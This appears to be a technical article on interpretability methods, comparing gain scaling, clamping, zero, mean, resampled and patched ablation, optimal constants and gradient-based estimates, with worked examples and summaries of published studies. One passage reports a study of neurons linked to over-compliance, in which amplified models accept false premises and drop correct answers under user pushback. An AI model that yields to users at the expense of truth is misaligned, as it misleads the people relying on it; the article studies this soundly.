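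To choose the group, they asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. This left out questions on which the model was merely inconsistent. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the words that contained the actual answer. For each neuron they then calculated its contribution, the length of what it adds to the residual stream divided by the length of what its whole MLP block adds:

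contribution = ‖a·v‖ ÷ ‖h‖

Here a is the activation, v is the output vector, h is the block's total output, and double bars denote a vector's length. The researchers averaged this number over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the answer words of false answers from everything else, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight "H-Neurons", which made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons, depending on the model. On new trivia questions, classifiers built on these neurons detected false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons.

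That is only a correlation, so the researchers multiplied the activations of the whole group by gains from 0 to 3. They wanted each neuron's contribution to grow in step with the gain. The neuron's own output, g·a·v, does so exactly, but the total in the denominator changes too:

contribution at gain g = ‖g·a·v‖ ÷ ‖h + (g − 1)·a·v‖

One neuron among thousands normally supplies so little of h that changing its gain barely changes the denominator, so its contribution becomes very nearly g times what it was. For example, if a neuron supplies 1% of the block's output and points in the same direction as the rest, a gain of 3 raises its contribution to 0.03 ÷ 1.02, or 2.94%, compared with 3% if the growth were exactly proportional. For a neuron that supplied 30%, the same gain would raise the contribution to 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 56%, compared with 90%.

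This argument covers what a neuron adds to its own block, but not how later layers respond. It also treats the neurons one at a time, although the experiment scaled them together. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation each neuron computed during the altered run, so a late-layer neuron's output could reflect changes to earlier neurons in the group as well as its own gain. Arora and colleagues avoided this with their clusters by setting each neuron to a multiple of its activation in the unaltered run. For a single unit, the two methods give the same result in any one pass through the network.

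Gao and colleagues suspected that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of the truth. They tested this in several ways:

- They asked questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers, and counted how often the model went along with it.
- They gave the model a passage with false information and counted how often its answers followed the passage.
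- After a correct answer, they told the model "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

Compliance generally rose with the gain on all of these tests. The average slope across the benchmarks was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and about 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of gain, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models are more robust, but the comparison is loose because the share of neurons they scaled also differed between models.

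Some curves did not rise steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, the tendency to give up correct answers rose and then fell as the gain increased. On the false-premise questions, compliance in some models dipped at intermediate gains. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushed the models' internal values outside their usual range.

These sweeps are good evidence that the group affects compliance. They are weaker evidence about hallucination in the ordinary sense, because none of the tests counted false answers to plain factual questions at each gain. The neurons predict such answers, and changing their gain changes how readily a model accepts something false from the user, but it is an inference that changing the gain also changes how often the model gives false answers. A compliance rate is a share of yes-or-no outcomes, so a smooth curve may come from many questions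 that each flip abruptly at a different gain. Gao and colleagues consider simple scaling insufficient for controlling models, since a control method has to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

### Fixing the prediction beforehand

An experimenter who tests hundreds of units against several output measures will find some curves that slope the right way by chance. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, guarded against this by choosing the measure and expected direction for each test in advance. They studied a network that takes each bidder's value for each item and outputs who gets the items and what they pay. They scaled 512 features learned by a sparse autoencoder, not the network's own units.

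For each feature, a language model wrote a short description based on auctions in which the feature was active, and chose one economic outcome, such as the seller's revenue or a bidder's utility. The correlation between the feature and that outcome set the predicted direction. After fixing the descriptions, outcomes and predictions, Kong and colleagues ran each auction in a separate set at gains of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They compared every result with the run at gain 1, which already used the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations, so reconstruction error did not count as an effect.

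A feature passed if its average slope was in the predicted direction and remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. The average outcome also had to move in the predicted direction at every step of the grid. Of the 512 features, 165 passed. When the researchers extended the grid to gains of 4 and 8, 158 of those still passed. The other seven failed because their response levelled off, changed direction or lost significance.

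For 163 of the 165 features, a straight line explained at least 95% of the variation in the average response across the four gains. With so few points, this is a lenient test of straightness. A response proportional to g^1.5 would pass at 97%, although it would grow 2.8-fold as the gain went from 1 to 2. A feature can also pass with only a small effect. Kong and colleagues singled out twelve well-described features with the steepest slopes for their outcomes, and raising the gain by 1 moved those outcomes by between 0.0005 and 0.24 standard deviations. The test is a strong check on the direction of the response, which they fixed in advance.

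### Silent units, clamping and adding

Kong and colleagues tested each feature only on auctions in which it was active. Scaling an inactive feature changes nothing, because 0 × g = 0. If a ReLU unit fires only on French text, its response curve will be flat on every English prompt, regardless of how the output would change if the unit fired. On the example network's contrast input, a1 is 0, so the margin stays at 0 at any gain. Smoother activation functions rarely give exactly zero, but doubling an activation of 0.01 is not a much better test, because it adds only 0.01.

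To find out what a silent unit's signal would do, the experimenter has to supply one, either by clamping the unit at a chosen value or by adding a fixed amount to its activation. The three methods treat the same activations differently:

| Clean activation | Gain of 2 | Clamped at 3 | 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A gain of 2 doubles the differences in a unit's activation between inputs, adding 1 preserves them, and clamping removes them. If the experimenter changes an active unit on one input at one token, the choice of method doesn't matter, because raising an activation from 2 to 4 is equally a gain of 2, an addition of 2 and a clamp at 4. The methods give different results when the experimenter applies the same setting to many inputs or tokens. For instance, clamping a unit throughout a prompt gives it the same activation at commas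 as at the words it normally responds to.

Scaling tests whether the network uses the unit's signal on a given input. Clamping the unit's activation or adding to it can show that the signal would be enough to change the output if it were present, even on inputs where the unit never fires by itself. That effect is no evidence that the unit contributes to the network's normal answer on those inputs.

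Unlike a gain, which is dimensionless, a clamped or added value is on the same scale as the unit's activation. That scale is arbitrary for a ReLU unit, so the experimenter has to choose the value by looking at the activations the unit reaches on ordinary inputs.

### The sentiment neuron

A well-known early example of clamping comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. The researchers applied a simple cut-off to this unit's final value and classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

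They then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step. These are the ends of a hidden value's range in this kind of network. With the unit at 1, the samples included "Best hammock ever!", and with the unit at −1, "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, and one began "Great little item."

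Clamping let the researchers choose the sentiment. Scaling would not have, because the unit's sign carries the sentiment, and a gain of 2 would have strengthened whichever sentiment the text already had. Clamping showed that the unit's signal could steer what the network wrote, but not how much the network depended on the unit when the unit was not clamped.

Radford and colleagues also inferred from the two accuracy figures that this single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that inference by deleting the unit from the classifier's inputs and training a new classifier on the rest. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

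| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit deleted | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone. The other units together evidently carry much the same information, so the sentiment unit's high accuracy did not mean that it alone carried that information.

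This ablation doesn't contradict the clamping result, because it removed the unit from a classifier's inputs and left the text generator unchanged. The new classifier could also learn to rely on other units, which a trained network can't do when an experimenter sets a unit's gain to 0. Neither experiment tested how the network would write reviews without its sentiment unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the network. It too had a sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign, so clamping it at 1 should produce negative reviews. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment in later language models, and that intervening on this direction changed the models' outputs.

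## Replacing the activation: zero, mean, resampled and patched values

Most ablation experiments overwrite a unit's activation, as Radford and colleagues did when they clamped the sentiment neuron. The replacement value can determine the result. In one language model, setting twelve neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while setting them to their mean values barely changed it.

The main choices are as follows, where x is the input under study and D is a set of inputs:

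| Replacement | Value v written into the unit |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over all inputs x′ in D |
| Resampled | a(x′) for an input x′ drawn at random from D |
| Patched | a(x*) for an input x* that the experimenter chooses |
| Optimal constant | the single v that gives the lowest average loss over D |

In each case the total effect is m(x) − m(x; a ← v). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation", "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" as other names for patching.

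### Replacement as a gain that varies by input

If a(x) is not zero, writing in the value v is the same as applying a gain of

g(x) = v ÷ a(x)

because g(x) × a(x) = v. Zero ablation has a gain of 0 on every input. The other replacements have a different gain on each input, depending on what the unit's activation would have been.

Suppose a unit's activations on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 10, so that its mean is 4. Writing in the mean is then equivalent to these gains:

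| Clean activation | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.4 |

Here, mean ablation strengthens the signal on three inputs out of four instead of removing it. This is common for units that are nearly inactive on most inputs and fire strongly on a few, because the strong activations pull the mean above the typical value.

The identity also means that a gain sweep may already include the result of a patch. If a unit's activation is 4 on some input, patching in a 3 gives the same result as setting g = 0.75 on that input. If v and a(x) have opposite signs, the equivalent gain is negative. This works for one unit at one token. When the experimenter patches a unit at every token of a prompt, the equivalent gain differs from token to token, so a sweep that uses the same gain at every token doesn't include that combination.

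The identity fails when a(x) is zero, since multiplying zero by any gain leaves it at zero. When a(x) is close to zero, even a small change in the activation can correspond to a very large gain. Raising an activation from 0.01 to 2 is a gain of 200, but it adds less to the unit's signal than raising an activation from 10 to 20.

### Removing a signal or removing its variation

We can split a unit's activation into its mean over D and the deviation from that mean on the current input:

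a(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zeroing and mean ablation give different results. Zeroing removes both the mean μ and the deviation δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If the rest of the network passes on changes in a fixed proportion w, the effect is w × (μ + δ(x)) for zeroing and w × δ(x) for mean ablation.

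Unit c in the example network is the most extreme case of this difference. Its activation is 3 on both the clean input and the contrast input, so μ = 3 and δ is always 0. Zeroing c on the clean input lowers the margin from 2 to −1, as in the gain sweep, so the effect is 3. Any value resampled from the two inputs is also 3, so replacing the activation with the mean or a resampled value is the same as a gain of 1. The margin stays at 2 and the effect is 0.

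Both results are right. The network needs the 3 that c contributes to favour the first answer on the clean input, but c does not help distinguish the two inputs. Asiaee proves that clamping a unit at a constant is the same as deleting the unit and adding the constant, times the unit's outgoing weights, to the next layer's biases. If we delete c and raise the margin's bias from −3 to 0, the network becomes m = a1 + a2 − r, which gives the same margins as before on both inputs. Zeroing c also deletes the unit, but leaves the bias of −3 uncancelled.

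The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore matters more in models whose units have means further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations on the 1% of units most involved in each of a range of grammatical tasks. In five models with mean activations very close to zero, the performance drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

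Averaging over inputs can hide an effect, as it can with response curves, especially in mean ablation. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, w is 1, and the margin always compares the same two answers. Replacing the activation with its mean, 2, changes every margin, but the effects are −1 and +1, so they average to zero. Resampling has the same problem. Averaging the squares or absolute values of the effects avoids it, as does using a measure such as loss that counts a change in either direction.

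### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

In the first of two studies, Yavuz found something close to unit c in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was between the correct letter and the other one.

Yavuz zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21, one at a time, and formed a group of twelve: the six with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient-based estimate. All the changes applied only to the last token of the prompt. Replacing the whole group gave these results:

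| Value written into the twelve neurons | Fall in the margin, as a share of the clean margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Activations from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Activations from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons' activations hardly varied from question to question. Their median size was 2.53, and their median distance from the neuron's own mean was 0.12, so zeroing changed a typical neuron about twenty times as much as mean ablation did. If the effect were proportional to the change, mean ablation would lower the margin by about 1%, close to what Yavuz measured.

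Several common checks had not revealed this. Zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers left the margin unchanged. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive and also appeared on rephrased questions. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. A nearly constant signal would pass all of these checks, because it is present for every question.

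The constant signal can't work exactly as unit c does, because c always favours the same answer, while the correct letter in Yavuz's questions was sometimes A and sometimes B. A constant that only raised the logit of A would increase the margin when A was correct and reduce it when B was correct. Since zeroing lowered the margin consistently, the neurons probably help later layers pass on an answer that other units have computed.

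Two features of the design limit the conclusion. Yavuz chose the neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large activations, whether or not those activations vary. The resampled values also came only from other capital questions in the same format. The neurons could carry information that those questions share, for example that the prompt calls for a letter, and resampling within the set would not change it. Resampling from ordinary prose would test this. Yavuz therefore claims only that there is no evidence of question-specific content on the tested questions. In the second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions were often as damaging as zeros.

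*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. The image model DINOv3 has a few "register" tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the picture. When the researchers zeroed these tokens' whole vectors after every layer, image classification accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they used each layer's average vectors instead, and 62.0% when they used register vectors from other images. It depended on having plausible vectors in those positions, but not on the values for the particular image.

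Mean ablation is sometimes as damaging as zero ablation. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with either its mean or zeros, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. One would expect this for a token whose content differs from image to image.

### When the wrong signal does more harm than none

Resampling can also have a larger effect than zeroing. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared the two on whole attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small. They scored each intervention by its average squared effect on the margin, divided by twice the variance of the clean margin. They took the replacement vectors from "donor" prompts with similar clean margins.

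On prompts that ask for a fact, the first MLP block scored 2.31 times as high when the researchers replaced its output with donor vectors as when they replaced it with zeros. In one case, the model correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the researchers replaced the block's output at the last token with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th among the possible next tokens. The block ranked only ninth of the model's 24 blocks when they used zeroing alone.

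The split into μ and δ explains when to expect this. Let σ² be the variance of a unit's activation, and suppose again that changes pass on in a fixed proportion w. The average squared effects are then:

- w² × (μ² + σ²) for zeroing
- w² × σ² for mean ablation
- w² × 2σ² for resampling, because the clean value and the random one both vary

Resampling therefore does more harm than zeroing when a unit's standard deviation is larger than the size of its mean. Suppose a unit is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Zeroing always changes it by 1, so the average squared change is 1. Resampling leaves it unchanged half of the time and changes it by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2. Yavuz's neurons are the opposite case, with a large mean and hardly any variation.

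Under this simple model, resampling can score at most twice as high as zeroing. Guo and colleagues' ratio of 2.31 is above that limit, so the first block's influence probably depends on the rest of the prompt as well, or passes through later nonlinear steps.

They then tested which part of the donor prompt caused the damage. The first block's score was 0.214 with donors that differed in both the subject and the relation (the kind of fact in question), 0.172 with donors that differed only in the relation, and 0.081 with donors that differed only in the subject. The block's output at the last token evidently carries more information about the relation than about the subject. Neither zeroing nor random resampling could have shown this, because the test depends on choosing which parts of the prompt to keep the same.

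### Patching from a chosen input

With patching, the experimenter makes that choice for each prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, the experimenter runs "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and writes one of them into the run on the Colosseum. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carries information about which landmark it is. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would test for the language of the prompt. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would test for the attribute the model has to recall.

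A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching a unit that tracks who the leader is should have an effect. A unit that promotes country names in general has much the same activation in both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. In the example network, c is 3 on both inputs, so patching it from the contrast input changes nothing.

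Patching can also change more than intended. If the second prompt is also longer or less common, the effect may come from those differences. Prompts that match token for token reduce this risk, but for many behaviours no such pair exists. A close match can also make the effect understate how much the network uses the unit, because the patched activation may still reflect what the two prompts have in common.

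Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of making the second prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model. They recommend making it by replacing tokens with other tokens. The main alternative is to add random noise to the vectors that represent the words, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise.

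### Noising and denoising

A patch can go in either direction between the clean input x, on which the model gives the answer under study, and the "corrupted" input x*, on which it doesn't.

- Noising runs the network on x and writes in a(x*). It tests whether the model needs the unit's clean activation to give the answer.
- Denoising runs the network on x* and writes in a(x). It tests whether the unit's clean activation is enough to bring the answer back.

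The gains for noising and denoising are reciprocals. If the unit's activation is 4 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted input, noising multiplies the clean activation by 0.25 and denoising multiplies the corrupted activation by 4. If the activation on the corrupted input is 0, as it is for a1 in the example network's contrast input, noising is the same as zeroing, and no gain can reproduce denoising because any multiple of 0 is 0.

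An effect in noising is the clean margin minus the patched margin, as usual. For denoising, it is more natural to report how much of the lost margin comes back:

share recovered = (patched margin − corrupted margin) ÷ (clean margin − corrupted margin)

If the clean margin is 5, the corrupted margin is 1 and patching the unit raises it to 4, the patch recovers 3 of the 4 points lost, or 75%.

Successfully denoising a late unit gives only limited evidence about what that unit does by itself, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron, which responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron needs the head's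 output to respond in a normal run.

Noising and denoising can therefore give different lists of important units, particularly when units combine their effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's value can harm a model in two ways. It can remove what the value conveyed about the input (deletion), and it can insert false information (which they call spoofing). In spoofing, the new value may fit a different input or contradict what the rest of the network has computed about this one.

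They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information were missing, the sensible output would be 50% for each answer, with a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

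v* = the v that minimises the average over D of L(output with a ← v, clean output)

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The loss at v* can't be higher than the loss from zero or mean ablation, since those also replace the activation with a constant. It also can't be higher than the average loss from random resampling, which is an average over many values, none of which does better than v* when used for every input. A patched value can give a lower loss than v*, because the experimenter chooses it to suit the particular input.

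The mean is the best constant if the output is linear in the unit, with a slope unrelated to the unit's activation, and the loss is the squared distance from the clean output. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Consider a gated unit whose activation is always either −2 or 2, and suppose that later ReLU units compute

ReLU(a + 1) − 2 × ReLU(a) + ReLU(a − 1)

This sum is 0 at both −2 and 2, so the unit has no influence on the output in any normal run. At the mean, which is 0, the sum is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so mean ablation and zeroing would both show an effect, although there was no influence to remove. The optimal constant is any value outside the range from −1 to 1, such as −2 or 2, and it gives an effect of zero.

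Li and Janson find v* by starting at the mean and improving it step by step with gradients. For a single unit, v* is one number, so it is enough to clamp the unit at a range of values and pick the one with the lowest average loss. Asiaee gives a cheaper approximation, which needs only the slope g and the curvature h of the loss with respect to the unit on each input:

v* ≈ (sum of h × a − sum of g) ÷ (sum of h)

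The sum of the curvatures must be positive. If the loss measures distance from the clean output, as Li and Janson's does, every slope is zero at the clean activation, and the formula becomes an average of the activations that gives more weight to inputs where the output is more sensitive to the unit. With activations of 1 and 5 and curvatures of 3 and 1, v* is about (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ (3 + 1) = 2, while the plain mean is 3.

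Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Patched values came from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Loss from the optimal constant, as a share of the loss from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
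|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Patched | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zeroing typically did about nine times as much harm as using the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all of this difference to spoofing, since any constant carries no information about the input. Using the best constant also produced a ranking of the components closer to patching's than any other general-purpose method did.

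Whether the extra harm is an error depends on the question being asked. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the component's information. Replacing the activation with a constant is a fair way to measure that, because the constant can be absorbed into the next layer's bias. But someone who plans to delete Yavuz's twelve neurons and change nothing else will lose 27% of the margin, even though most of that loss would count as spoofing.

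Li and Janson acknowledge other limits of the method. No constant is neutral if every value a component can take strongly indicates some particular input. In searches for small subnetworks, the fitted constants may also make the model use mechanisms it didn't previously rely on for the task.

### Peak ablation

A simpler method is to set the unit to its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest one. They reason that a neuron has a resting value, usually near zero, and moves away from it when it detects something. Unlike the mean, this value doesn't shift when a few inputs produce very large activations.

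One comparison of peak, mean, zero and resampled values used neurons in attention layers, not MLP units. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. With a random half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros and between 18% and 27% with values resampled from random text. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation gave statistically indistinguishable results. Most of the neurons had activations centred on zero, so these three values were often nearly the same.

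### What researchers have adopted

Researchers have used optimal ablation mostly as a point of comparison. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the same gradient-based search for the parts of a model that perform a task, using patched, mean and optimal values. They scored each result by how far the selected parts' behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. For GPT-2 Small on a task like Li and Janson's, patched values scored 0.03, means 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, patched values scored 0.07, means 0.21 and optimal constants 0.11.

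The comparison favours patching because the benchmark used patched values for scoring too. The benchmark also fitted the constants before the search, while Li and Janson fit them during the search. Optimal ablation also became too slow on the larger models.

Recent studies still often use zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means as a check. *GKnow* (2026), which ablates neurons involved in gender bias, also reports results for zeroing in the main text and for means in an appendix. Its stated reason is that earlier work on bias more often reported zeroing, which makes results easier to compare but doesn't show that zero is the better value. When Arora and colleagues tested their method on the MIB benchmark, they used patched values from paired prompts, as the benchmark requires.

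For a single unit, all of these replacements are cheap enough to run side by side, and a disagreement between them is informative in itself. The choice of which to rely on follows from the question:

| Question | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on the unit's signal at all? | Zero | A constant signal looks like information about the input |
| Does the signal's variation across these inputs matter? | Mean | The mean may be a value that the unit never takes, and effects of opposite sign can cancel |
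| What happens if the unit carries the signal for some other input? | Resampled, with several draws | False information adds to the effect |
| Does the model need the unit's information about one particular difference? | Patched into the clean run (noising) | The unit may matter for something that both prompts share |
| Is the unit's clean signal enough to restore the answer? | Patched into the corrupted run (denoising) | A late unit gets credit for earlier steps |
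| How well could the network do with a fixed value here? | Optimal constant | The value depends on the chosen inputs and loss |

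## Estimating gain effects for many units at once

Every intervention described so far takes at least one run of the network per unit and input. Ablating all 458,752 MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B one at a time would take that many forward passes for a single prompt. Treating each token position separately multiplies that number by the number of tokens in the prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. At a hundred runs per second, testing them all would take about ten months. Researchers therefore estimate every unit's effect at once, then run the real experiment only on the units that look important.

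### The slope at a gain of 1

The estimate comes from the slope of the response curve at g = 1, where the network is unmodified. A unit sends g × a(x) to later layers, so raising the gain by a small amount h raises the signal by h × a(x). The margin then changes by h × a(x) × ∂m/∂a, where ∂m/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as the unit's activation changes. Dividing by h gives the slope:

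dm/dg at g = 1 = a(x) × ∂m/∂a

Let D stand for this number. If the response curve were a straight line with slope D, the margin at gain g would be m(x) + (g − 1) × D, and the effect would be

estimated effect of gain g = (1 − g) × D

The estimated effect of ablation is therefore D, and the estimated effect of doubling the signal is −D. By the same reasoning, the estimated effect of replacing the signal with a value v is (a(x) − v) × ∂m/∂a.

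An ordinary forward pass supplies the activations. The gradients come from a backward pass, which starts at the output and computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. One backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes and gives the gradient for every unit in the network:

```
function estimate_ablations(x, units):
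    clean  = run(x)
    slopes = gradient(clean.margin, units)
    for each unit in units:
        estimate[unit] = clean[unit] * slopes[unit]
    return estimate
```

In a transformer, this gives a separate estimate for each unit at each token. Summing a unit's estimates over all tokens gives the slope for a gain applied at every token. The gradient includes every later route to the output, so D estimates the total effect. To estimate the direct effect, the experimenter treats the outputs of later layers as constants during the backward pass.

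In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced the version for patched values, where v is the unit's activation on a second prompt. It takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure

Mozer and Smolensky used the gain derivative in 1988 to decide which units to remove from a network. They gave each unit i an "attentional" coefficient αᵢ, which multiplies the unit's activation before the next layer reads it:

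activation of unit j = f(sum over i of wⱼᵢ × αᵢ × activation of unit i)

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and f is an S-shaped activation function. The coefficient αᵢ is therefore the unit's gain. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it:

relevance of unit i = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

Measuring relevance for n units on p training examples takes n × p presentations. Mozer and Smolensky instead approximated it by −∂E/∂αᵢ at αᵢ = 1, computed with a backward pass. The coefficients stay at 1 and only serve to define the derivative. The minus sign is there because relevance is the error after removing the unit minus the error before, and because error, unlike the margin, is lower when the network does better.

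One test of the measure used a small network with four on-off inputs, A, B, C and D. The network's output had to be on when A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). After training, one of the two hidden units responded to the rule and the other to the exception. The rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 possible combinations of inputs, and the exception unit for one. Over 100 training runs, the average estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

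These figures use the absolute difference between each output and its target as the error. With the more usual squared difference, the order reversed, and the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The derivative of the squared error is proportional to the remaining difference, so it shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target. The network always learned the exception last, which left more error on it than on the other inputs. Suppose the output misses its target by 0.01 on each of the 15 ordinary inputs and by 0.2 on the exception. The squared error then gives the ordinary inputs a total weight of 15 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.3 and the exception a weight of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With the absolute difference, every input has a weight of 1, so the ordinary inputs total 15 and the exception 1.

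The same problem can arise in a language model when the output measure is the probability or log probability of the correct answer, because every unit's slope is then small on prompts the model answers confidently. Using the margin avoids this.

Even with a suitable measure, the estimates can be the wrong size. In another of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, only one of four input units was needed to solve the task. Its measured relevance was 5.36, but its estimated relevance was 0.46. That estimate was still well above those for the other three units, which were all between −0.03 and 0.01.

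### When the slope is zero but the effect is not

The estimate can also miss an important unit. Suppose an input to the example network gives a1 = 2, a2 = 1 and c = 3. Then r = ReLU(2 + 1 − 2) = 1, and the margin is 2 + 1 − 1 + 3 − 3 = 2. A small increase in a1 raises the margin directly and lowers it by the same amount through r, so the gradient for a1 is 1 − 1 = 0, and the gradient for a2 is 0 for the same reason.

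| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Estimated effect of ablation | Measured effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The estimate is right for three of the units but wrong for a1. With a gain of g on a1, the margin is 2g + 1 − ReLU(2g − 1). It rises from 1 to 2 as g goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 2 because r offsets any further increase. The slope at g = 1 is therefore zero, and the estimate misses the change below g = 0.5.

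Using the slopes along the whole curve corrects the error. The slope is 2 over the first half of the range from 0 to 1 and zero over the second half, so integrating it gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, the measured effect. This works for any unit whose response curve has no jumps, because adding up the slope of a curve between two points gives the difference in height between them:

∫ (dm/dg) dg from g = 0 to g = 1 = m(g = 1) − m(g = 0)

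In practice, the experimenter averages the slope at a few evenly spaced gains. At gains of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the slopes for a1 are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and their average is 1.

For a single unit, this method takes far more compute than ablation, since it needs four backward passes and ablation needs only one forward pass. It saves time only when many units share the same path. If we scale a1 and a2 together, the margin is 3g − ReLU(3g − 2), and the gradient for each unit is 1 until g reaches 2/3 and zero after that. The method therefore credits 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 to a1 and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 to a2. These shares add up to 2, the whole change in the margin, but neither matches the effect of ablating that unit alone.

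### Integrated gradients and conductance

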